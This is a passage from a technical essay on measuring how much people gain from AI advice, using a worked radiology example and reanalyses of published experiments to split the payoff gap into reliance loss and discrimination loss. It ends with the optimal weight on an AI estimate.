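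The uncertainty estimate also depends on what the analyst resamples. Guo and colleagues resample individual decisions, which treats 20 decisions by one person as if they came from 20 people. This understates the uncertainty if some participants are consistently more trusting than others. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) resamples whole participants instead. The experiment compared people managing stock with a standard ordering method, a language model doing the same job, and people who had both the method and the model's recommendations. The better of the first two arrangements scored 0.484 on average, and people with the language model scored 0.534, about 10% more. The bootstrap gave a one-sided p-value of 0.0001, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

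### Choosing between two answers, or giving any answer

The potential defined above belongs to an agent who may give only the person's answer or the AI's. We can call this the pick-one potential. In later work, Guo and his co-authors drop that restriction. The agent in Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, sees all the signals and may take any action:

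$$R^{*} = \mathbb{E}_v\big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[S(a,\theta) \mid v]\big]$$

The any-answer potential treats the unaided judgment and the AI's prediction as two more signals in $v$. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity in terms of losses, as the lowest expected loss for someone who has both the human's information and the AI's. No one with that information can do better on average, however they decide.

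In the running example, the two potentials are equal as long as nothing the doctor can see picks out agreements in which both answers are probably wrong. They come apart when there are more than two possible answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person working with an AI may settle on an answer that neither of them first proposed. Suppose that a multiple-choice question has four options. The person gives A a 50% chance, C 45% and B 5%. The AI gives B 50%, C 45% and A 5%. If the options were equally likely to begin with and the two have independent evidence, we can combine their views by multiplying:

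| Option | Person | AI | Product | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 10% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0250 | 10% |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 80% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The person's first answer is A and the AI's is B, so the pick-one agent has a 10% chance of being right. Someone who learns why the AI ruled out A could reach C and be right 80% of the time, so the pick-one potential is not a ceiling here. Guo and colleagues still use it as the maximum for an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with four-option questions from the law school admission test. Participants in that experiment could, in principle, have scored above it.

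The same thing can happen with answers on a scale. If a house is worth $200,000 and the person estimates $180,000 while the AI predicts $230,000, the midpoint of $205,000 is closer than either. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their pick-one framework does not suit such tasks.

The two potentials can differ even when the person and the AI agree on a yes-or-no question. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease that a doctor should treat only if the probability that the patient has it is high enough. Suppose 1% of patients have the disease and treatment is worthwhile above 50%. The doctor notices a symptom, and the AI finds a pattern in the patient's records. Each finding is 20 times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. Either finding alone raises the probability to about 17%, so both the doctor and the AI advise against treatment. If the two findings are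 independent given whether the patient has the disease, together they raise it to about 80%, which makes treatment worthwhile. A pick-one analysis would miss this because the doctor and the AI give the same advice.

The any-answer potential can also be very far out of reach. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an AI prediction based only on the scan adds nothing for a rational agent who already has the scan, and neither does an explanation computed from the scan and the prediction. Such an agent extracts everything the image contains, which no radiologist can do. An any-answer potential is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst says which signals it includes. A potential based on the doctor's answer, the AI's answer and the type of case sets a much lower standard than one based on every pixel.

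### When every case is unique

Counting works in the running example because the signals repeat, but real scans never repeat. An analyst who treats every case as unique has only one outcome for each signal, so the estimated chance that the AI is right is 100% if it was right in that case and 0% if it was wrong.

The "best" policy in this analysis follows whoever turned out to be right. It overfits because it fits chance outcomes in the data as well as the real pattern. In the running example, it earns 100 points on the 100 disagreements, for a total of 190 out of 200. An any-answer agent would also correct the ten shared errors and earn all 200. If the potential on the disagreements is taken to be 100, the trusting and sceptical doctors each appear to have wasted 36 points, when they really wasted 12. Even a doctor following the best possible policy would appear to have wasted 24.

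Bootstrapping does not reveal this error. Whoever was right in the original data is still right in every resample, so the calculated potential on the disagreements is 100% each time. The estimate therefore looks very precise even though it is badly wrong.

Xu and colleagues found that the difference can be large in practice. On 952 test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and people were right on a further 8.9% of questions that the AI got wrong. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would therefore give 77.8% accuracy. Xu and colleagues tried choosing between the AI's answer and the human's based on how confident each was. This raised accuracy to 69.3%, about a twentieth of the possible improvement over the AI alone. The AI's confidence was distributed similarly for its right and wrong answers, so it was little help in deciding when to use the human's answer.

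The 77.8% figure is too high as an estimate of the pick-one potential, because it assumes that someone could tell in advance which answer was right. Accuracy could still exceed 77.8%, though, because a person who saw the AI's reasoning might have found the right answer to some of the 211 questions on which both answers were wrong.

### Grouping similar cases

The analyst can avoid overfitting by grouping similar cases. Grouping the disagreements by visible type, routine or unusual, brings the potential back to 76. But the groups can be too small. Suppose the analyst splits each type into groups of five by something irrelevant, such as the patient's room number, and in each group follows whoever was right more often. In a few groups, that will by chance be whoever is less accurate on that type of case.

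The next table shows the average results if the percentages in the example are the true long-run chances. The last column shows the results of applying each rule to 100 new disagreements. In the bottom row, the analyst treats each new case like a single past case of the same type.

| How the analyst groups the disagreements | Points on the original 100 | Points on 100 new ones |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 60 | 60 |
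| Routine and unusual | 76 | 76 |
| By type, then into random groups of five | 79 | 71 |
| Every case separately | 100 | 64 |

Finer grouping always looks better on the original cases, but it helps on new cases only as long as the groups reflect real differences. A gap between the two columns is therefore a sign of overfitting, which an analyst can check for by setting some records aside.

Guo and colleagues use this to bound the potential. They get the upper bound by treating every record as unique. For the lower bound, they group similar signals with k-means, an algorithm that divides records into a chosen number of clusters. They choose that number by cross-validation, working out the rule on some of the records and testing it on the rest. This gives a lower bound because a rational agent could always use the same groups and ignore the remaining detail, so the true potential must be at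 least as high.

On the disagreements in the running example, these bounds are 76 and 100, so the trusting doctor's loss could be anywhere from 12 to 36 points. The analyst could not tell from the bounds alone whether a doctor who earned 76 had made any mistakes.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three published experiments, reporting the upper bound in their main results and using the grouped version as a check. Their conclusions were the same with both. This supports the overall pattern more than the exact size of the losses, because overfitting can also distort how the gap divides into reliance loss and discrimination loss.

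Guo, Ustun and Hullman later made the choice of groups more systematic. They try many numbers of clusters and discard any grouping whose payoff is at least 0.01 higher on the training records than on the test records. Among the rest, they keep the one with the highest payoff. In the table above, this rule would reject the groups of five and the separate cases, then select the two types over a single group.

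Guo, Ustun and Hullman also warn that people who saw the original cases may be able to exceed a grouped potential. Suppose some of the unusual scans are blurred, the AI does especially badly on those, and the analyst's groups don't distinguish them. A doctor who notices the blur could then exceed the grouped potential. Their solution is to show participants the grouped signals instead of the originals. That could work for a short list of facts about a house, but a radiologist who sees a composite of similar scans is no longer doing the same job. In most real settings, the analyst has to accept that a doctor who exceeds the grouped potential probably used something the groups left out or had private information.

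Sometimes the analyst can choose the groups by hand. For an experiment in which people judged whether videos were fake, Guo, Hartline and colleagues replaced the videos with seven yes-or-no features, such as whether the picture was blurry or a face flickered. These features have only 128 possible combinations, so counting becomes feasible. However, the potential payoff then doesn't account for anything else visible in the videos.

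### Learning the posterior

When cases never repeat, an analyst can estimate the posterior by grouping cases or by training a model to predict the state from the signals. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the second method. The analyst treats the model's predicted probability as the posterior, chooses the best action and scores that action against the real outcome. This method also works for signals such as images and free-text reports.

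The model's predictions have to be calibrated, so that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of being right in unusual disagreements, but the model estimates 45%. Siding with the doctor is still the best action in those cases, so the estimated potential stays at 76. If the model estimates 55% instead, the analyst will follow the AI in every disagreement and estimate the potential at only 60.

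Guo, Wu and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of damage. It uses the expected calibration error, the average distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. The payoff that the analyst could recover by consistently swapping one action for another is at most

$$2 \times (\text{highest payoff} - \text{lowest payoff}) \times \text{expected calibration error}$$

Good calibration is not enough on its own. The AI is right in 60 out of 100 disagreements, so a model that assigns it a 60% chance of being right in each one is perfectly calibrated. But the model's estimates are the same for routine and unusual cases, so they miss the entire gain from telling the two apart.

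The choice of learning algorithm can change the answer considerably. Guo, Wu and colleagues estimated how much chest X-rays add to predictions of heart trouble, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, with three algorithms:

| Algorithm | Calibration error | Brier score | Estimated gain from the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.039 | 0.834 | 0.086 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.026 | 0.841 | 0.108 |
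| Neural network | 0.036 | 0.853 | 0.076 |

The highest estimate is over 40% larger than the lowest. The theoretical limit doesn't narrow the range much, because for linear regression it is 2 × 0.039 = 0.078, nearly as large as the estimated gain.

The neural network has the best Brier score but the smallest gain. This is odd because the payoff in this task is the Brier score, given here as 1 minus the average squared error, so the algorithm with the best score should show the largest gain. Perhaps the two columns come from different sets of cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues take the results as support for judging algorithms by their calibration, since gradient boosting has both the lowest calibration error and the largest estimated gain, but three algorithms on one dataset are weak evidence for that.

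Comparing several algorithms on records that none of them trained on is a sensible precaution. If a rule achieves a high payoff on new cases, someone with the same signals could have achieved it too, so the true potential payoff must be at least about that high.

### When some mistakes cost more

All of these estimates depend on the payoff function. So far the doctor has earned one point for each correct answer, which makes a missed disease exactly as bad as a false alarm. Suppose instead that a missed disease costs five points and a false alarm costs one. It is then worth diagnosing the disease whenever its probability is above one in six:

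$$\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}} = \frac{1}{1 + 5} \approx 17\%$$

If, in the running example, the AI predicts "disease" in half of the disagreements of each type and is equally reliable whichever prediction it makes, the probability of disease is as follows.

| Disagreement | Number | Chance of disease | Best diagnosis, equal costs | Best diagnosis, misses five times as costly |
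|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, AI says disease | 30 | 80% | Disease | Disease |
| Routine, AI says healthy | 30 | 20% | Healthy | Disease |
| Unusual, AI says disease | 20 | 30% | Healthy | Disease |
| Unusual, AI says healthy | 20 | 70% | Disease | Disease |

With the new penalties, the best policy is to diagnose the disease whenever the doctor's judgment or the AI's prediction is positive. This produces 50 false alarms and no misses, for a total penalty of 50 points. The old policy would produce 12 false alarms and 12 misses, for a total of 72.

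Suppose that a doctor follows the new policy and an analyst grades the decisions by the number of correct answers. The doctor is right in only 50 of the 100 disagreements, 26 fewer than the supposed potential and 14 fewer than either the trusting or the sceptical doctor. Going case by case, the analyst finds apparent overreliance on the AI in 20 unusual cases and apparent underreliance in 30 routine ones, although every one of those decisions was correct by the payoff that the doctor cares about.

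The penalties for mistakes also determine whether a signal is worth anything. In an example from Wu and colleagues, someone must decide whether to salt a car park overnight. The penalty is 100 points for failing to salt when it freezes and 10 points for salting when it doesn't, so salting is the better choice if the chance of freezing is above about 9%. The forecast gives a chance of 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often. The average penalty is 8.0 points for never salting and 5.7 points for salting only on the two riskier forecasts, so the forecast is worth 2.3 points a night. If both mistakes had a penalty of 10 points, salting would not be worthwhile at any of these probabilities, and the forecast would be worth nothing. An experiment with those payoffs could not detect any benefit from presenting the forecast better.

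### Comparing signals when the costs are unknown

Often nobody can say exactly how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm, but it may still be possible to show that one signal is better than another however the two errors are weighed. The statistician David Blackwell gave a way to do this in the 1950s. One signal is Blackwell more informative than another if its potential payoff is at least as high in every decision problem. This is always true when someone could produce the second signal from the first by discarding detail or adding noise. The original cases are more informative than the analyst's groups in this sense, which is why grouping gives a lower bound on the potential payoff in every decision problem.

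When the state has two possible values, it is enough to compare signals on problems with two actions, in which the best action changes at a single threshold probability. A doctor who regards a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 17%, and one who regards them as equally bad has a threshold of 50%. If one signal does at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well for every payoff function.

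Guo and colleagues ran this test on five image models that predict heart trouble from chest X-rays. At thresholds 0.01 apart, they calculated how much each model's prediction would add to the information in the radiologists' reports. VisionTransformer added more than the other four models at every threshold, and Inception v3 added the least. A hospital choosing among the five could therefore pick VisionTransformer without first deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. However, its advantage under the Brier score was slight, so the ordering might change at some thresholds with a different sample of patients.

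Many pairs of signals have no such ordering. For example, one AI might be excellent at confirming the disease in obvious cases and another at ruling it out. The first is more useful for deciding on risky surgery, which requires near-certainty, and the second for deciding who can skip further tests.

For these situations, Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest a worst-case analysis that calculates the value of a signal at every threshold and reports the lowest. Over the full range this will often be zero, because at a threshold such as 0.1% almost any patient gets further tests regardless of the signal. It seems more useful to take the minimum over the thresholds that doctors might plausibly have.

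Even with a clear ordering of signals, the diagnosis a particular doctor should have made still depends on the threshold. But an analyst can work out how much the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake would have to change before the best policy did. In the running example, the probability of disease in a disagreement is always 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%, so the original policy is best for any threshold between 30% and 70%. As long as neither kind of mistake is more than about 2.3 times as bad as the other, the trusting doctor followed the AI too often and the sceptical doctor too rarely.

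## Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

The trusting doctor lost 12 points by following the AI too often, and the sceptical doctor lost 12 by following it too seldom. Neither lost points by choosing the wrong cases, because the trusting doctor followed the AI in every routine disagreement before following it in any unusual ones, and the sceptical doctor followed it only in routine ones. Most people make both kinds of mistake, so their payoff gap combines the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom with the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate the two losses by calculating the most each person could have earned while following the AI exactly as often as they actually did.

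### The best payoff at a person's own rate

Imagine a rational agent who has to follow the AI in a fixed share $\gamma$ of the disagreements but can choose which ones. The highest payoff this agent can earn is the constrained benchmark:

$$R^m(\gamma) = \max_{a \in \{h,\,m\}} \mathbb{E}[S(a,\theta)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(a = m \mid m \neq h) = \gamma$$

To calculate it, the analyst ranks the disagreements by the AI's expected advantage, which is the expected points for its answer minus those for the person's own answer. The agent follows the AI from the top of the list down until the quota runs out.

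In the 100 disagreements of the running example, the AI's advantage is 0.6 points in a routine case and −0.4 points in an unusual one. The agent therefore fills the quota with routine cases and turns to unusual ones only when those run out. An agent who must follow the AI in $n$ disagreements earns

$$40 + 0.6n \ \text{ if } n \leq 60, \qquad 100 - 0.4n \ \text{ if } n \geq 60$$

This rises from 40 points at $n = 0$ to the full 76 at $n = 60$, then falls to 60 points at $n = 100$.

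The constrained benchmark lies between the potential payoff $R$ and the realised payoff $B$, so it cuts the payoff gap in two. Guo and colleagues express both parts in units of $\Delta$, the difference between the potential and the baseline:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

The agent and the person follow the AI equally often, so any difference between their payoffs comes from the cases in which they follow it. The person did no better than the baseline if the two losses add up to 1, and worse if they add up to more.

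Reliance loss doesn't show whether a person followed the AI too often or too rarely, so the analyst has to compare the person's reliance rate with that of the best policy. The loss also isn't proportional to the difference between the two rates. In the example, following the AI in 20 too many disagreements produces a loss of 8 points, while following it in 20 too few produces a loss of 12.

### A correct rate with the wrong cases

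Suppose that two more doctors see the same patients. Person A follows the AI in 54 of the 60 routine disagreements and 26 of the 40 unusual ones, a reliance rate of 80%, and earns 62 points. The most that anyone could earn by following the AI in 80 cases is 68 points, by following it in all 60 routine cases and 20 unusual ones. Person A's reliance loss is therefore (76 − 68)/16 = 8/16, and the discrimination loss is (68 − 62)/16 = 6/16.

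Person B follows the AI in 36 routine and 24 unusual disagreements, like the earlier doctor who picked 60 at random and earned 52 points. Person B's reliance rate is ideal, so the reliance loss is zero and the discrimination loss is 24/16.

The next table gives the losses in points. Dividing by 16 converts them to Guo and colleagues' units.

| | Disagreements in which they follow the AI | Points earned | Best at the same rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
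|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 80 | 62 | 68 | 8 | 6 |
| Person B | 60 | 52 | 76 | 0 | 24 |
| Trusting doctor | 90 | 64 | 64 | 12 | 0 |
| Sceptical doctor | 40 | 64 | 64 | 12 | 0 |

Judged case by case, Person B overrelies on the AI in 24 unusual disagreements and underrelies on it in 24 routine ones. These errors cancel out in the reliance rate, but they still lower the expected score. Each time Person B follows the AI in one of these routine cases instead of one of the unusual ones, the reliance rate stays the same and the expected score rises by one point.

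Errors can also cancel out between people, so Guo and colleagues calculate the constrained benchmark separately for each participant. If we pooled the trusting and sceptical doctors, their average reliance rate would be 65%, close to the ideal. The best payoff at that rate is 74, so we would attribute 2 of their 12 lost points to reliance and 10 to discrimination. Blaming discrimination would be wrong, because neither doctor ever followed the AI in an unusual case while refusing it in a routine one.

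### When bad luck looks like bad judgment

The split is only as accurate as the estimate of the potential payoff. Treating every case as unique raises the potential on the disagreements from 76 to 100. It also raises the constrained benchmark to 80 points, because someone with Person A's 80% rate could, with hindsight, follow the AI in all 60 cases where it was right and in 20 where it was wrong. The unit is now 100 − 60 = 40, so Person A's reliance loss becomes 20/40 and the discrimination loss 18/40.

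As fractions, these look much like the earlier 8/16 and 6/16. The points tell a different story:

| | Reliance loss | Reliance loss with hindsight | Discrimination loss | Discrimination loss with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Person A | 8 | 20 | 6 | 18 |
| Person B | 0 | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Trusting doctor | 12 | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| Sceptical doctor | 12 | 20 | 0 | 16 |

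The 24 points that even the best policy seems to waste all show up as discrimination loss, although they are due entirely to luck.

Hindsight can also set the wrong target for the reliance rate. When there are only two possible answers, the hindsight agent follows the AI in the share of disagreements where the AI was right. In the example this is 60%, which happens to match the rate under the best policy. But if the doctor couldn't tell routine cases from unusual ones, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time, and that would count as overreliance in the hindsight analysis.

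This matters for the published results because the main figures in Guo and colleagues' reanalyses of three experiments use the hindsight version. Their check with grouped signals is more reassuring for some experiments than for others.

### Fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) had each participant judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine. Each participant received one of several levels of help from an AI that was right 87% of the time, and each level had 80 participants.

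| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| AI's answer | 61.9% |
| AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| AI's answer and a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and a statement that it was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

These figures also show why combining people's answers with the AI's could add so little. If the AI and unaided people made errors independently, at least one of them would be right on about 94% of the reviews, so even an agent that always knew which of the two to follow would beat the AI by only about 7 points.

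Guo and colleagues also compare the heatmap with the accuracy statement. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the group that saw the accuracy statement had a smaller discrimination loss. Lai and Tan's own results are consistent with this. People who saw the statement followed the AI significantly more often when it was right than when it was wrong, while the difference among people who saw the heatmap could have been due to chance.

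This effect is odd, because the statement was the same for every review and so gave no information about where the AI would fail. Guo and colleagues suggest that it taught people how the AI's answers relate to the truth. Perhaps people who knew the AI was good overruled it only when they felt sure. But Lai and Tan found that telling participants the AI was only 50% accurate also made them follow it more than giving no statement did. People seem to have responded more to seeing a number than to what it meant.

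Reliance is also hard to measure here because no participant judged the same review with and without the AI. Guo and colleagues instead model the unaided judgment as a draw from the answers that unaided people give. Those answers were close to coin flips, so someone who ignored the AI completely would still match it in up to about half of the cases where the drawn answer differed from the AI's. That person's measured reliance rate would be nearly 50% even though their true rate was zero.

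### Law-school admission questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, suspected that earlier studies had found no benefit from teamwork because the AI was much better than the people. For one task, they chose 20 reasoning questions from a preparation book for the law school admission test. The AI got 65% right, and people in a pilot study got 67%. If their errors were unrelated, at least one would be right on about 88% of the questions, which leaves far more room for improvement than the hotel reviews did.

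Five groups of about 100 people each answered the questions. One group worked alone, one saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and three saw those plus an explanation. For the explanations, a researcher wrote short arguments for the AI's top answer, for its top two answers, or for one or two depending on its confidence. People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence scored 20.1% higher, in relative terms, than people working alone, and also scored higher than the AI. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores further. In general, explanations for only the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations encouraged people to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

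Guo and colleagues confirm that people in every group with the AI's help followed it more often than the best policy would have, but they find that this overreliance lowered payoffs only slightly. The constrained benchmark was very close to the potential, so nearly all of the payoff gap was discrimination loss. They conclude that explanations should help people see which of the AI's answers are likely to be wrong, since adjusting people's general level of trust would improve payoffs very little.

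Overreliance can do little harm if the extra cases are close calls. Suppose the AI's chance of being right in a disagreement varies evenly from 0% to 100%, and the person knows this chance. The best policy is to follow the AI in half of the disagreements. Someone who follows it in 60% loses only 1 point per 100 disagreements, because the AI's chance of being right in the extra cases is between 40% and 50%. Someone who follows it in 70% loses 4 points. The running example has no close calls, so following the AI in the first ten extra cases loses 4 points.

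That explanation doesn't fit the hindsight version, where an answer is either right or wrong. Part of the reason there may be that the questions had four options, so the person and the AI could give different wrong answers. In those cases, it makes no difference which one the person follows.

The reported losses could also depend on which cases the quota covers. The definition applies it to disagreements, but the procedure Guo and colleagues print ranks all of a participant's cases, including the agreements. In the running example, that procedure would turn Person A's 80% into a quota of 160 cases out of 200. The agent could use it on the 60 routine disagreements and the 100 agreements, where following the AI changes nothing, and still earn 76 points. Person A's reliance loss would drop from 8 points to zero, and the discrimination loss would grow from 6 to 14. The code behind the published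 figures may well remove the agreements first, but this is worth checking because including them would produce the reported pattern of overreliance that causes almost no loss.

Like the main analysis, the check with grouped signals gave a modest reliance loss and a large discrimination loss. But I don't think it can rule out hindsight in this experiment. Everyone answered the same 20 questions, so the records that Guo and colleagues held out for cross-validation contain the same questions as the rest. If the groups are fine enough to tell the questions apart, the agent can learn from the other records that the AI is wrong on a particular question, and this will also be true every time that question appears in the held-out records.

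Discrimination loss measured in hindsight is weak evidence that people misused the AI's advice on these logic questions. Hindsight would be a fair standard for a perfect reasoner, who could work out every answer from the text. But we already knew that people found the questions hard, and the loss largely measures how many they couldn't solve.

### Predicting re-arrest

The third experiment shows a harmful error in the opposite direction. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, had 531 people predict whether offenders would be re-arrested within three years. For 25 of the offenders, participants saw an estimate from a statistical tool whose estimates, when converted to yes-or-no predictions, were right 66.3% of the time. About half the participants saw the estimate from the start, and the rest answered once before seeing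 it and again afterwards.

Participants who answered both before and after seeing the tool's estimate were right 56.7% of the time at first and 57.6% afterward. Their first answers differed from the tool's in 38.3% of cases, and we can work out from the published percentages that they switched to the tool's answer in about 18% of these. The tool was right in about 63% of them, because with two possible answers, its 9.6-point lead in accuracy over the first answers must come entirely from the disagreements.

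These figures allow a rough version of the constrained benchmark. Participants switched to the tool's answer in about 7 of every 100 cases. Even if the tool had been right all 7 times, their accuracy would have risen only from 56.7% to 63.7%, still below the 66.3% they would have reached by always following it. They followed the tool too rarely for a better choice of cases to close the gap. Luck can't explain the result either, because the calculation already assumes perfect hindsight.

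Distrust does not explain all of this, because the tool displayed only a probability and participants decided for themselves how high a risk justified predicting a re-arrest. When their own estimate was below 50%, they still predicted a re-arrest 26% of the time, even though they were paid for accuracy. They adopted the tool's implied answer in 49.8% of disagreements when it pointed to a re-arrest and in only 14.8% when it pointed to none. Someone who considers a 40% risk enough to predict a re-arrest may accept the tool's estimate completely and still contradict its implied answer.

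Guo and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of answer supports this reading. People's probability estimates scored better with the tool than without it, but their yes-or-no answers scored about the same either way.

Guo and colleagues also conclude that answering first improves reliance. They find a lower reliance loss among people who answered before seeing the estimate, along with a slightly higher discrimination loss. I would not put much weight on this. Fogliato and colleagues found that the final yes-or-no answers differed from the tool's in 34.6% of cases in both groups. Only one group recorded first answers, so the other group's reliance rate depends on first answers that it never gave. Guo and colleagues also say that the check with grouped signals confirmed all their conclusions, but in their sentence about this experiment, they attribute the lower reliance loss to the people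 who saw the estimate from the start. This may be a writing error, but as written it contradicts the main result.

### Both faults at once

A larger reanalysis suggests that people commonly both reject correct AI advice and adopt wrong advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, including those of Lai and Tan and of Fogliato and colleagues. In every 100 cases, people disagreed with a correct AI about 21 times and with a wrong AI about 13 times. In these disagreements, they adopted the correct advice 34% of the time and rejected the wrong advice 80% of the time.

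By these figures, people followed the AI in about 29% of disagreements, although it was right in about 62%. They were only somewhat more likely to follow it when it was right (34%) than when it was wrong (20%). They reached the right answer in about 17.5 of the 34 disagreements, compared with 21 if they had always followed the AI.

Berger and colleagues interpret this with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart) from the criterion (how much evidence they require before acting). Here, sensitivity corresponds roughly to discrimination and the criterion to the reliance rate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends the same approach because people with equal accuracy can have different criteria and therefore make different mistakes.

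The correspondence isn't exact, because the usual measure of sensitivity, $d'$, assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve. In the running example, where evidence comes in only two strengths, $d'$ is about 1.4 for a doctor who follows the best policy and 0.7 for the trusting doctor. Both order the cases perfectly and differ only in how often they follow the AI, so the gap in $d'$ wrongly suggests a difference in skill. Guo and colleagues' split avoids this problem and also measures errors by the loss they cause. But it requires an estimate of how good each case looked in advance, while $d'$ requires only the correct answers.

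### Why each loss is not its own training target

A supervisor who uses the two losses as a training plan could lower a person's score. Suppose the supervisor tells Person A, who has a reliance loss of 8 points, to follow the AI less. The expected score would rise from 62 to 70 only if Person A gave up the AI's answer in 20 unusual cases and no routine ones. If Person A instead picked the 20 cases at random from the 80, about 13 or 14 would be routine. The reliance rate would then be ideal and the reliance loss zero, but the expected score would fall to 56.5.

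The same advice is even worse for someone who can't tell the two types of case apart. Their best option is to follow the AI every time, which earns 60 points. By Guo and colleagues' measure, this person has a reliance loss of 16 points and no discrimination loss, because someone who always follows the AI can't pick the wrong cases to follow it in. Cutting back to the ideal rate of 60% would turn them into Person B and reduce their earnings to 52 points, even though the two losses seem to indicate good judgment and too much trust.

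The problem is that the split corrects the two errors in a particular order. It first assumes that the person follows the AI at their current rate but chooses the cases perfectly, and then counts the remaining gap as reliance loss. Reliance loss is therefore what the person would gain by changing their rate *after* learning to tell the cases apart. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. In the running example, a doctor who learned which cases the AI handles well would also have good reason to adopt the right rate, so teaching that skill could remove both losses.

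Even a large discrimination loss doesn't show what to teach. Guo and colleagues note that people may misjudge how often the AI is right or how often they are right themselves. They suggest giving people information about the AI's accuracy for the first problem and about human accuracy for the second. But when there are only two possible answers and the person and the AI disagree, their chances of being right add up to 100%, so you can't tell from choices alone which one the person misjudged. Person B might think the AI is good at unusual cases or might underestimate doctors' judgment in them.

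Another option is to stop asking people to judge the advice. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which one person and the AI answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides. In simulations with the recorded answers, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than showing people the AI's advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right but rejected it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. By my arithmetic, that gives about 21 right answers in the 34 disagreements, roughly the same as always following the AI. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from ending the underreliance. The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

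Other ways of dividing the payoff gap come closer to identifying its causes. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models how a worker combines their own evidence with the AI's. It calculates how much accuracy the worker would lose by overlooking the overlap between the two, even with the right level of trust, and attributes the rest of the shortfall to trusting the AI too little. These two parts also add up exactly to the total shortfall. Two analyses can therefore both be correct when one divides a shortfall into reliance and discrimination losses and the other divides it into losses from double-counting and distrust.

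This analysis assumes that the person's final answer is either their own or the AI's. The doctor who moved from 30% to 45% when the AI said 80% ended up with neither, so there is no reliance rate to set for the rational agent. Guo and colleagues still report the two losses for the probability estimates in the re-arrest experiment, but those figures are hard to interpret because most people moved only part of the way towards the tool's estimate.

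## Weighing the AI against one's own judgment

When a person's final answer lies between their own estimate and the AI's, the question is how much weight they gave the AI's estimate rather than how often they followed it. The weight of advice measures this, but an analyst needs to know the best weight to tell whether a person's weight is too high or too low.

### The best weight on two estimates

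Suppose the doctor in the running example also has to estimate the width of some tumours in millimetres, and the payoff is minus the squared error. Neither the doctor nor the AI tends to guess too high or too low. The variance of the errors (their average square) is 1 for the AI and 4 for the doctor, so a typical error is about 1 mm for the AI and 2 mm for the doctor. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The prior is flat, so every width is equally plausible before the scan.

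If the doctor puts weight $w$ on the AI's estimate and $1-w$ on their own, the variance of the final error is

$$w^2 \times 1 + (1-w)^2 \times 4$$

This is lowest where its slope is zero, so $2w - 8(1-w) = 0$ and $w = 0.8$. With independent errors, the best weight on the AI is always the person's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances, here 4/(1 + 4). The final variance is then 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. Because the doctor's and the AI's errors sometimes cancel, this is lower than the AI's own variance of 1, even though the doctor is much less accurate. The potential payoff is −0.8.

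Now take one doctor who gives the AI a weight of 0.95 and another who gives it 0.65:

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 \times 4 = 0.9125 \qquad 0.65^2 + 0.35^2 \times 4 = 0.9125$$

Both have a payoff gap of 0.1125, although one overrelies on the AI and the other underrelies on it. The gap is $5(w - 0.8)^2$, so it depends only on how far the weight $w$ is from 0.8.

The unaided judgment shows whether the doctor relied too much or too little on the AI. If the doctor first says 20 mm and the AI's estimate is 30 mm, a final answer of 29.5 mm means the doctor gave the AI a weight of 0.95, and 26.5 mm means a weight of 0.65.

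An average weight can mislead in the same way as an average reliance rate. A doctor who switches at random between weights of 0.95 and 0.65 averages the ideal 0.8 but still has an error variance of 0.9125.

### When the errors overlap

The doctor and the AI look at the same scan, so a blurred edge might mislead both of them. Suppose their errors have a covariance of 1, which means that they tend to err in the same direction. The variance of the final error gains a third term:

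$$w^2 \times 1 + (1-w)^2 \times 4 + 2w(1-w) \times 1$$

The best weight is now

$$w = \frac{4 - 1}{1 + 4 - 2 \times 1} = 1$$

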